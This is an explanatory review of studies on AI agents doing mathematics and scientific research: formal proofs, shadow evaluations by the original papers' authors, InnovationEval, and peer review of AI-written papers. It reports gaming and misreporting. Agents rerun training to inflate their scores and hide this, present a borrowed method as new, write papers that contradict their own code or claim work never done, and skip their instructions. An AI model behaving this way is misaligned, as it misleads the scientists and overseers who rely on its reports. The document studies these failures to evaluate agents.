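Agents have become very good at mathematics with checkable answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level questions with known answers. That leaves little room for improvement, so open problems are now the more informative test.

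On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9% of them and fully solved a smaller share.

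About 45% of the 722 papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. People have to check the other 400 or so by reading them. Nobody can referee hundreds of mathematics papers in a day, so the fact that only three were withdrawn doesn't show that the error rate is low.

A success rate of 9% would make a human assistant useless, because someone would have to read ten bad proofs to find each good one. The arithmetic is different when checking is cheap:

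cost per correct result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

To use invented prices, suppose that one attempt in ten succeeds and each attempt costs $100. If an expert charges $2,000 to check a proof, each correct result costs $21,000, of which $18,000 goes to checking failed proofs. If a computer can check a proof for $10, each correct result costs $1,100. The agent also has to write its proof in Lean so that the computer can check it, but this can take much less time than finding the proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a run in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

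Agents can also explore more widely when failed attempts have little consequence. In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model worked on the Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain zeros of a function important to the study of prime numbers all lie on one line. The model started with more than 600 ideas and ran about 60 helper agents. It proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%, but it didn't prove the hypothesis itself.

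Agents can also check mathematics that people have already accepted. On October 26, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, described in its paper *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists every finite simple group. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, turned it into checked code in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. In September, agents at Anthropic had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checked code.

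These projects had a great advantage over most research because mathematicians already knew the statement and had a proof to follow. Still, the result is finished in a way that a scored experiment seldom is, because nobody needs to reread 15,000 pages to know whether the steps are valid.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Someone still needs to read the formal statement, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes it but can't check whether it is the statement mathematicians had in mind. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. An agent that declares *a* and *b* to be natural numbers can therefore prove that *a* − *b* is never negative, and Lean will accept the proof, although the claim is false in ordinary arithmetic. In a long formalisation, a mistake like this can be in any one of hundreds of definitions. Checking definitions is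 much less work than checking a whole proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject.

A correct statement may also answer a different question from the one people care about most, and a proof assistant can't determine which question matters. The Navier–Stokes problem, for example, has several versions. OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow can break down when an outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people who talk about the problem mean the version with no such force, which the proof doesn't address. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, nevertheless said that the problem "has apparently been settled".

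Lean doesn't require a proof to be readable, either. Mathematicians had to read and condense the August result on the Riemann hypothesis before others could follow the argument. The first two papers about the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript took the construction as given and studied what it depends on. Mathematicians want to know this because an idea that works in one proof may work in others. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them.

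A mechanical check also cannot rank results by importance. OpenAI's 372 problems count equally in the total, whether a whole field was waiting for the answer or one author had mentioned the question in a footnote. In September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies harm the subject by using mathematical problems as benchmarks. Gusev and Bernal Neira disagree that aiming AI at famous problems is itself harmful, but they share the worry that results can be announced before people have understood them and credited earlier work.

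## What happens when the research question is open-ended?

A person, rather than a scoring program, has to judge the answer to an open-ended question. Kirgis and colleagues chose judges who had already spent months on the same question. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers know the subject far better than an average conference reviewer, whose verdict depends partly on luck.

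### Two shadow evaluations

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It was about whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's parameters. The other, led by a researcher at the University of Toronto, was about the detector described earlier, which raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate.

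Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had a cloud computer, access to the open web, helper agents, GPU credit and $3,000 of model credit, and could check its remaining money and time at any moment. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators how likely an agent was to earn at least a weak acceptance. The median answer was 30%.

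The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the detector paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

The persona agent chose five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and fine-tuned a model towards each one. It treated each resulting change in the model's parameters as a direction and studied how the directions relate to each other. It measured whether a trait had grown stronger mainly by counting words typical of that trait. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that this may be circular, since a model fine-tuned on cheerful text will use cheerful words even if nothing else about it has changed. The traits looked hand-picked, and the results didn't hold when the agent extended them to ten traits. The agent's own comparison also showed that changing the parameters worked no better than an existing method, which adjusts the model's internal signals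 as it runs, so the paper gave no reason to use its approach.

The detector agent tested several signals inside the prediction model that might reveal a loss of accuracy. None worked well enough, and the agent concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". He accepted the individual findings because they matched his own experience, but rejected the general claim. The agent also proposed an alarm that does not use the model's internals. It beat two established detectors on artificially altered data. On data that had changed naturally, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing gets 0.5, and the agent did not run the established detectors on that data. Nguyen thought the alarm was either a copy of one published method or a fraction of another, depending on which description in the agent's paper was right.

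Both reviewers were also impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. One of the persona agent's results surprised Africa. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that fine-tuning only on the style of such answers changed how the model sounded without making it act harmfully.

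The agents handled the engineering better than the collaborators had expected. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU-hours, collected outside reviews by email and wrote scripts to reproduce their results. The only obstacle they could not overcome was a fault in OpenClaw itself. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

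### How the agents spent six days

In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues had noticed that agents settled on an approach too early, so they added a rule that an agent could not start writing its paper in the first 48 hours unless a helper agent judged that it had explored enough. The rule didn't help much. The persona agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but after some encouraging results from the first, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then set out to show that the problem had no solution.

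Small tests make such early rejections unreliable. If a quick test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tests three sound ideas once each will discard all three about a third of the time. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so every hasty rejection moved them towards a duller one. Greedy search has a similar problem, but it discards settings rather than whole research directions.

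A helper agent reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. The detector agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject". The helper agent also found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and in one review it described the five traits as "the friendliest possible case". But the reviews listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but claimed little. Africa wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

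Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the AI reviewer had better judgment than the AI researcher, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

The agents could still correct particular mistakes. In response to one review, the persona agent ran a stronger comparison with a rival method, which overturned the agent's main claim. When a new experiment seemed to reverse the detector agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Neither agent used what it had learned to start again with a different approach, although both could have had a helper agent start without the old assumptions.

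By the original five-day deadline, both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rejected, along with lists of what they would do with more time. One had declared itself finished seven hours early. Kirgis and colleagues gave them another day. The persona agent spent nine hours of it testing a new method on three GPUs, but the method failed. The detector agent submitted its final draft with two hours and 59% of its model credit left. A person would probably have used all the time and credit available. One explanation is that models learn how long work takes from text written by people. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these agents didn't take that into account when planning their work.

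The agents also stopped following some of their instructions. They acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run but later ignored them. Only one of the two used the paid review each had been given, and both exceeded the length limits for the abstract and the paper. Compaction may be partly responsible, because a rule left out of a summary no longer affects what the agent does.

The three interventions described earlier all helped the agents. The experimenters asked for the rewrite because the first versions were nearly unreadable. They also repaired OpenClaw so that it restarted an agent with a short summary whenever the fault crashed its session, which happened 14 times to the detector agent and five times to the persona agent. The agents lost some of their memory in the restarts, but the detector agent failed in much the same way as the persona agent despite restarting nearly three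 times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper, then gave the agent the review and restarted it. This agent found and used a dataset with a real shift instead of an artificial one. Nguyen had wanted more data of this kind in the first paper. The agent also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. But it spent most of its money moving between ideas before it tested one at scale, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The experimenters judged that the paper had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution. They report no grade from the original authors for this run.

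### Rediscovering a training method

The researchers who wrote a paper may be hard to please, so a test that does not depend on their opinion is useful. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI that uses measurements to compare an agent's invention with a human one. The agents had to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents' models had not seen the SDPO paper, and the agents had no internet access.

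This task is only partly open-ended. A program could measure whether a method improved on the existing baseline, but the agent had to think of the method, build it, interpret the experiments and decide when to give up. Epoch AI ran one agent on GPT-5.6 Sol and another on Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours. Each agent's result is its improvement over the baseline as a share of SDPO's improvement.

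On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35%. But it also made training much slower, so fewer training steps would fit in a fixed amount of time. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, the share fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods the agent had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

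Both agents nevertheless reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked, because they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance. The effect can be large. Suppose a method does nothing and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The average run will show no gain, but the best of five runs will beat the baseline by about 1.2 points on average, the best of ten by about 1.5, and the best of 20 by about 1.9.

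The agents' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention reruns in its own. Both agents described their new methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, anyone who receives such a paper has to read the training logs to find out whether there is a result.

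GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI's test was in progress, and both showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by rebuilding part of SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO", then presented its method without mentioning where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the paper. Even with these advantages, none of the three agents matched the score in the original paper.

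Even when given the idea, Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that works, much as the persona and detector agents gave up on their hypotheses after a few weak tests. This suggests that agents lack more than good ideas. Unfamiliar methods are difficult to implement correctly, so an early failure may be due to a bad idea or to bad code.

InnovationEval has covered only one invention so far, and it was a successful one. Many human research projects fail, and a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and one attempt might not match SDPO either. The 15% figure therefore comes from comparing an ordinary attempt by an agent with one of the better results of human research.

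### Fifteen projects proposed by scientists

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also supplied the research direction, and had experts set the standard before the agents started work. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published these, and they thought each would deserve publication if done well. They also specified what a successful paper would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 turned these proposals and requirements into detailed instructions and marking schemes, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

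The projects come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and require only computation. In some, the agent has to find a better method, such as one that needs fewer random samples to train a model of how atoms interact. About half are exploratory. In one of these, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes wrong, and has to decide which experiment would show this.

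Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, a suitable computer (with eight powerful GPUs for projects that needed them) and the complete list of conditions. It had no time limit. If it stopped before it considered the work complete, the scaffold relaunched it, for up to five rounds. GPT-6 Astra then marked each submission four times for integrity (whether the paper matched what the agent did), completeness (whether all required files and records were there) and sufficiency (whether the work met the scientist's conditions for success).

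Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none passed all three checks. Only one paper was both honest and complete, and it did not meet the scientist's conditions for success. These are the results for five of the nine agents:

| Model | Papers passing the integrity check, of 15 | Integrity conditions met | Scientist's conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
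| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |

The integrity check failed 114 papers. Of these, 90 didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. A paper could have more than one of these faults.

The zero is partly a result of strict marking. A paper fails if it misses a single condition, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record, such as a plan written before the tests or a separate log for each training run. Many published papers would fail on those grounds. If a project has 40 conditions and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 40 about one time in eight. If the chance for each condition is 84%, it will meet all 40 about one time in 1,000.

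Under a more lenient count, which requires a paper to meet at least 90% of the conditions for success, four of GPT-6 Astra's papers pass, along with three each from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and two from Claude Fable 5. These near misses could be worth a scientist's time, but that depends heavily on which condition is missing. The failures go beyond paperwork, since 83 of the 135 papers missed the scientific targets and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation.

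Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 randomly chosen runs to see how the agents had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program to start the experiments included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a second program to check for missing results, and took the list of expected results from the faulty first one. The check reported 41 results out of 41, and the agent relied on it in every later review, although four planned experiments had never run.

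In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on without meeting it. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline in one test but did worse when trained on the full data and on all three new materials. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged the failure and wrote the paper anyway. In 21 runs, the agent did something easier than the work it had been asked to do.

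More running time didn't seem to help. When the same agent worked on different projects, its longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. On the same project, slower agents tended to do worse, probably because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. The agents chose when to stop, so these results don't show whether making a good agent continue would help.

### A catalogue of failures

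These studies describe similar behaviour, but each covers a limited set of projects. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 100 tasks in seven fields, drawn from an initial pool of 5,878 scientific papers. Of these tasks, 70 are open-ended and 30 have a measurable target. In each one, the agent is told what was known before the paper appeared and what that knowledge didn't explain, but not the paper's method or conclusions, and has to investigate from there. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, giving 800 runs with an average of 92 steps.

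On the open-ended tasks, Fei and colleagues assessed whether the agent's process was rigorous and its report consistent with its own evidence, rather than whether it had reached the same conclusion as the published paper. Experts read complete runs, noted every failure they saw and grouped the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs.

An AI judge that read only the transcripts of 50 runs found 64% of the failures that experts had found in them. A judge that followed a detailed checklist and could also open the code, logs and data found 81%. Access to these files matters because some failures can't be detected from the report alone, such as when it describes a method that the agent never ran.

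Fei and colleagues attribute all 45 patterns to agents' lack of a "metacognitive loop". An agent with such a loop would compare what it wrote with what it found, revise the work when the two disagreed, and ask whether its whole approach was sound. This explanation fits the faulty checking program, the ten rounds of minor revisions and the unspent model credit.

The diagnosis is plausible, but there is weaker evidence that the fault lies in the models rather than the scaffolds. The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations, but six used Claude Code, and the other two used similar general-purpose scaffolds from OpenAI and Google, with a different model in each. A weakness common to such scaffolds would produce the same patterns. Fei and colleagues say they didn't test whether a better scaffold could supply the missing loop. They are also less confident in their labels for failures of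 thinking and adaptation, on which the diagnosis largely depends, because experts found it harder to agree on these than on plain contradictions between a report and its code.

### Why some agents were honest and others were not

The studies disagree about how honest the agents are. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw output and code and found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting work to support a more attractive conclusion. Their agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the data went against them. In InnovationEval, both agents took advantage of chance and omitted or downplayed this in their reports, and most of the papers in *Into the Unknown* failed on integrity.

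Differences between models can't be the main explanation, because some of the same models took part in more than one study. Claude Opus 4.8 honestly gave up its claims in the shadow evaluations but failed the integrity check on all 15 of the scientists' projects. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance when it worked on the detector, but it concealed its reruns in InnovationEval and passed the integrity check on six of the 15 projects.

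| | Shadow evaluations | InnovationEval | *Into the Unknown* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent had to produce | A paper of conference quality | A method with a better score | A paper that meets a list of conditions |
| Could it report failure and still hand in what was asked for? | Yes, as a negative result | No | On some projects |
| What counted as dishonest | Hidden or misrepresented work | Inflated scores and claims of novelty | Any listed mismatch or false claim |
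| Who looked for it | The experimenters | The experimenters | An AI judge with a marking scheme |

Much of the difference between the shadow evaluations and *Into the Unknown* probably comes from how an integrity failure is defined. The integrity check fails a paper for one discrepancy, whether the agent meant to mislead or lost track of what it had done. The detector paper might well have failed it too. Nguyen noticed that its main text and an appendix gave completely different rules for raising the alarm, and he had to ask which had produced the results.

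For InnovationEval, the more likely explanation is that the agents had a score to raise. Repeating a training run is an easy way to raise it, and an agent that found no useful method had nothing else to show. The agents in the shadow evaluations could write up a failure as a negative result, and both did. Some collaborators of Kirgis and colleagues argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, since it let the agent complete a paper without solving the problem. An early negative result is at least a more useful failure, because a reader can see from the paper that the agent hasn't answered the question.

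Checking during the run may also have made a difference. Kirgis and colleagues told the lead agent to double-check what its helpers reported. Helpers invented or misrepresented results in five cases, and the lead agent caught all five before they reached the final paper. None of the studies varied one of these conditions while keeping the others fixed, so it is uncertain how much each contributed.

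### Small samples, scaffolds and newer models

Two rejected papers are very little evidence about how often agents fail. An agent that could answer half of such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. *Into the Unknown* has 15 projects, but an agent with a 10% chance of complete success on each would still have none about one time in five. The case that these agents usually fall short therefore depends on the studies agreeing, and on the detailed records of how each run went wrong.

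The graders in the shadow evaluations were neither blind nor neutral. Africa remarked that the agent had missed the point of his own paper, a complaint an outside reviewer could not make. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they released the reviews and much of the underlying material so that other experts can judge. The main criticisms don't depend on taste, which is the best support for their view. For example, the agent drew a sweeping conclusion from a handful of failed signals, which is a mistake whichever method the reader prefers, and the agent's own reviewer had pointed it out.

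Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. They say this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They also disagreed about why the agents failed, with some blaming a lack of creativity and others blaming faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early belief.

*Into the Unknown* avoids some of these problems because the scientists set their conditions in advance. But its judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the model that did best as a researcher, and a model may favor work like its own. Such a bias would affect the ranking of the agents more than the main result, since GPT-6 Astra failed its own papers too.

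A better scaffold might have helped, and 11 of the 12 collaborators in the shadow evaluations thought beforehand that a stronger one would, or might, prevent a failure. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agent in Codex failed in similar ways, and that an earlier agent in OpenClaw had built and released an iPhone app by itself. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to study the trial runs and improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, the same fault it was supposed to correct, and the changes didn't solve the main problems. This shows that the obvious improvements aren't enough, but it doesn't rule out a scaffold designed for open-ended work, such as one that forces the agent to start again after several rejections.

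More time would probably not have changed much for agents that left most of their credit unspent, although the original authors had spent months on their questions and used far more GPU-hours. More thinking at each step did help. In the trial runs, without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature less carefully and wrote papers so poor that nobody sent them to the reviewers.

Newer models may matter most. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 as a researcher, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research, and they plan to repeat the experiment with stronger models. *Into the Unknown* tested older and newer models on the same projects, which gives some idea of the trend. Claude Opus 4.8 met 60% of the scientists' conditions and Claude Opus 5.5 met 80%, while the number of papers that passed the integrity check rose from none to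 four. GPT-5.6 Sol met 75% of the conditions and had six papers pass, compared with 84% and 11 papers for GPT-6 Astra. No model had yet written a paper that met all of a scientist's conditions for success.

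## Can reviewers tell a finished paper from a draft?

Most papers go to peer reviewers, who have limited time, usually judge the text alone, and have rarely spent months on the same question. In 2025, reviewers began to recommend accepting papers that AI systems had written almost entirely on their own. How much such an acceptance proves depends on how people chose the paper and what its reviewers could see.

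### The first acceptances

The AI Scientist, a system developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, produced complete papers for about $15 each, mostly for model usage, according to *The AI Scientist* (2024). In an outside test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), five of the 12 ideas failed, and the system produced seven manuscripts with simpler experiments for $42, or $6 each. Each manuscript also took about 3.5 hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. The testers thought the cost was remarkable and the quality relatively low.

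*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes submitting three papers by the system's second version to a workshop on negative results and unexpected findings at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, usually for early results. The organisers agreed to the experiment and warned reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, without saying which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as they had arranged beforehand.

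That paper tests a change to the training of a small neural network, meant to help it handle unfamiliar arithmetic expressions by combining parts it already knew. The change didn't help, and the reviewers liked the clear account of an idea that failed. But Yamada and colleagues went through the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data, so the network could have memorised many of the answers. One of the paper's graphs also contradicted its text. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions these faults. One of those two reviewers recommended acceptance but chose a confidence level that means the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

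The workshop's standard was also fairly low. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. They judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the conference.

Intology's system Zochi passed a harder test in 2025, when ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, about one in five (ACL, 2025). Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* reports that the final review score put the paper in the top 8.2%. People gave Zochi only a general research area, and it chose the direction, invented the method and ran the experiments.

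People made the figures for Zochi's ACL paper, corrected the citation formatting, checked all the results and code over several rounds, and wrote the replies to reviewers. A workshop had already accepted an earlier version, and Zochi then improved the method. Intology submitted only this paper because its staff thought it valuable enough. ACL therefore accepted a result that people had already selected and checked. Zochi may well have done most of the science, but the acceptance doesn't show what its unchecked drafts are like.

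### Selection and luck

The AI Scientist's workshop paper also went through several rounds of selection. The system proposed about 40 ideas, and Yamada and colleagues picked three. They ran the whole process several times on each idea, read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and that they did not measure how often it would.

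The distinction matters because runs are cheap. Suppose that one run in ten produces a paper good enough for a workshop. The chance of getting at least one such paper from n runs is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^n

If each run independently has a 10% chance of producing a good paper, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one. At $15 each, the runs cost $300, but someone then has to read all 20 papers and recognise the good one. Anyone who sees only that paper will overestimate the system.

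Reviewers' inconsistency makes selection partly a matter of luck. The organisers of NeurIPS measured this inconsistency in 2014 and again in 2021 by sending a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment, in which the committees didn't know about the duplicates. They disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35%.

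In 2021, an accepted paper had a 51% chance of being rejected by another committee, almost the same as in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which revisits the earlier experiment, notes that committees choosing at random would have agreed on only 23.5% of the papers they accepted, while the real committees agreed on about half. The reviewers were clearly responding to something in the papers, but a single decision did not measure it reliably.

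Stricter selection didn't make the decisions more consistent. When one committee chose a paper for a talk or other special attention, the other committee did the same only about one time in nine. Reviewers also disagreed about serious mistakes. In four cases, one committee accepted a paper that the conference eventually rejected for a fatal flaw.

A committee also accepted about 15% of the papers that the other committee rejected, so someone who submitted ten such papers to a new committee could expect one or two acceptances. People wrote those papers, and the rate for AI drafts may be lower, but an agent can produce ten more drafts in a week. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence about a paper, and even weaker evidence about the system that wrote it. The system's acceptance rate over many unselected papers would be much more informative.

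Some researchers have begun to report every run. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) settled the instructions over 13 development runs, then let an ordinary coding agent choose its own questions. All five final runs produced a complete paper with results that others can recompute, without any research input from people. AI reviewers that read only the papers rated them at or near workshop level. Reporting all five avoids selection among the final runs, but it doesn't establish how far those reviewers should be trusted.

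### Four attempts at Lossfunk

Trehan and Chopra (2026) also describe their failures in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. At the research group Lossfunk, they built a system of six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Code running the experiments and writing the papers. The agents generated ideas from more than 135 published papers, and Trehan and Chopra narrowed these ideas to four after asking the source papers' authors about quality and feasibility. Three of the four attempts failed during the experiments or their evaluation.

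The fourth produced a paper on why one method of detecting attacks on chatbots doesn't work. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one. The paper also passed the organisers' audit of its code. A human reviewer and two AI reviewers each gave it a borderline score of 4. All three criticised its limited scope, and two also criticised its weak comparisons. The third AI reviewer gave it a 6, a strong accept, and found no significant weaknesses.

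From the four attempts, Trehan and Chopra identify six ways in which the agents went wrong:

- *Habits from training data.* The agents used outdated software commands and familiar data formats even when their instructions specified others.
- *Drift from the plan.* After a training job ran out of time with 1% of its steps complete, an agent replaced the planned method with a simpler standard one.
- *Loss of context.* Agents invented new settings instead of looking up those in the plan, so the conditions of the experiments became inconsistent.
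- *Overexcitement.* They declared success after experiments that had plainly failed, and described a draft as "the first ever paper" in its area.
- *Thin knowledge of the field.* In one case, an agent went on to test its hypothesis although its baseline performed 95% below the published level.
- *Weak scientific taste.* One plan used a fixed dataset for a method that has to learn by interacting with its surroundings.

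A good reviewer could spot the last two in a careful paper, because it should report the baseline's score and the design of the experiment. Drift and lost settings may not show in the paper at all. In the successful attempt, the agents didn't notice that some of their output was degenerate until a person intervened.

People also stopped most of the failing experiments and used Claude Code to edit the paper twice, the second time to tone down its claims. The venue's checklist nevertheless classes the writing as at least 95% AI, the most autonomous category. That may be fair as a measure of who produced the words, but the small human share included removing exaggerations that a reviewer might have believed. Four attempts are too few to show how common each failure is, and the models date from 2025.

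### Judging the text, then opening the files

AI reviewers may be able to read all these papers if people can't. Yamada and colleagues built one that combines five separate reviews into a decision. On papers from after its model's training cutoff, it matched ICLR's decisions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers) of 66%. The two NeurIPS committees also scored 66% when their decisions were compared with each other.

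Their errors were opposite, however. A second human committee rejected 52% of the papers that the first had accepted, and accepted 17% of those it had rejected. The AI reviewer rejected only 17% of the accepted papers, but accepted 52% of the rejected ones. If ten out of 100 AI-written drafts deserved acceptance, the human committee would accept about five of them and 15 of the others at these rates, while the AI reviewer would accept about eight and 47. The AI reviewer rejects fewer good papers, but it's a poor filter when most drafts are weak. Not every AI reviewer is lenient, since the agents' own reviewer in the shadow evaluations never recommended acceptance.

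*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of a paper's text alone with reviews of its text, code and logs. Its test, ResearchArena, gave three ordinary coding agents (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5) short guidelines and 13 computer science topics, from compilers to computer vision. Each agent chose its own research questions and wrote three papers per topic, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

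The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that sees only the manuscript, scored all the papers on a scale of 0 to 10. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, and human submissions to ICLR 2025 averaged 5.42. This similarity is weak evidence of quality, because the reviewer's scores barely separated the human papers that ICLR had accepted from those it had rejected. The accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 in human reviewers' scores. Zhang and colleagues also read each of the system's reviews and classified the verdict. The reviewer favoured accepting only 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 52% of the rejected human papers.

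Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the authoring agent's files. They compared reported numbers with the saved results and looked up the references online. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files together.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
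| Papers that contradict their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues group the third and fourth rows under "fabricated results". Some papers did invent results or report comparisons that no one had run, but the category also includes settings in the text that differ from those in the code, and real references with the wrong details. An experiment is underpowered if it is too small to support its conclusion, for instance because it uses one small dataset or a single random starting point. A departure from the plan might be a missing baseline or a test that the agent specified but never ran.

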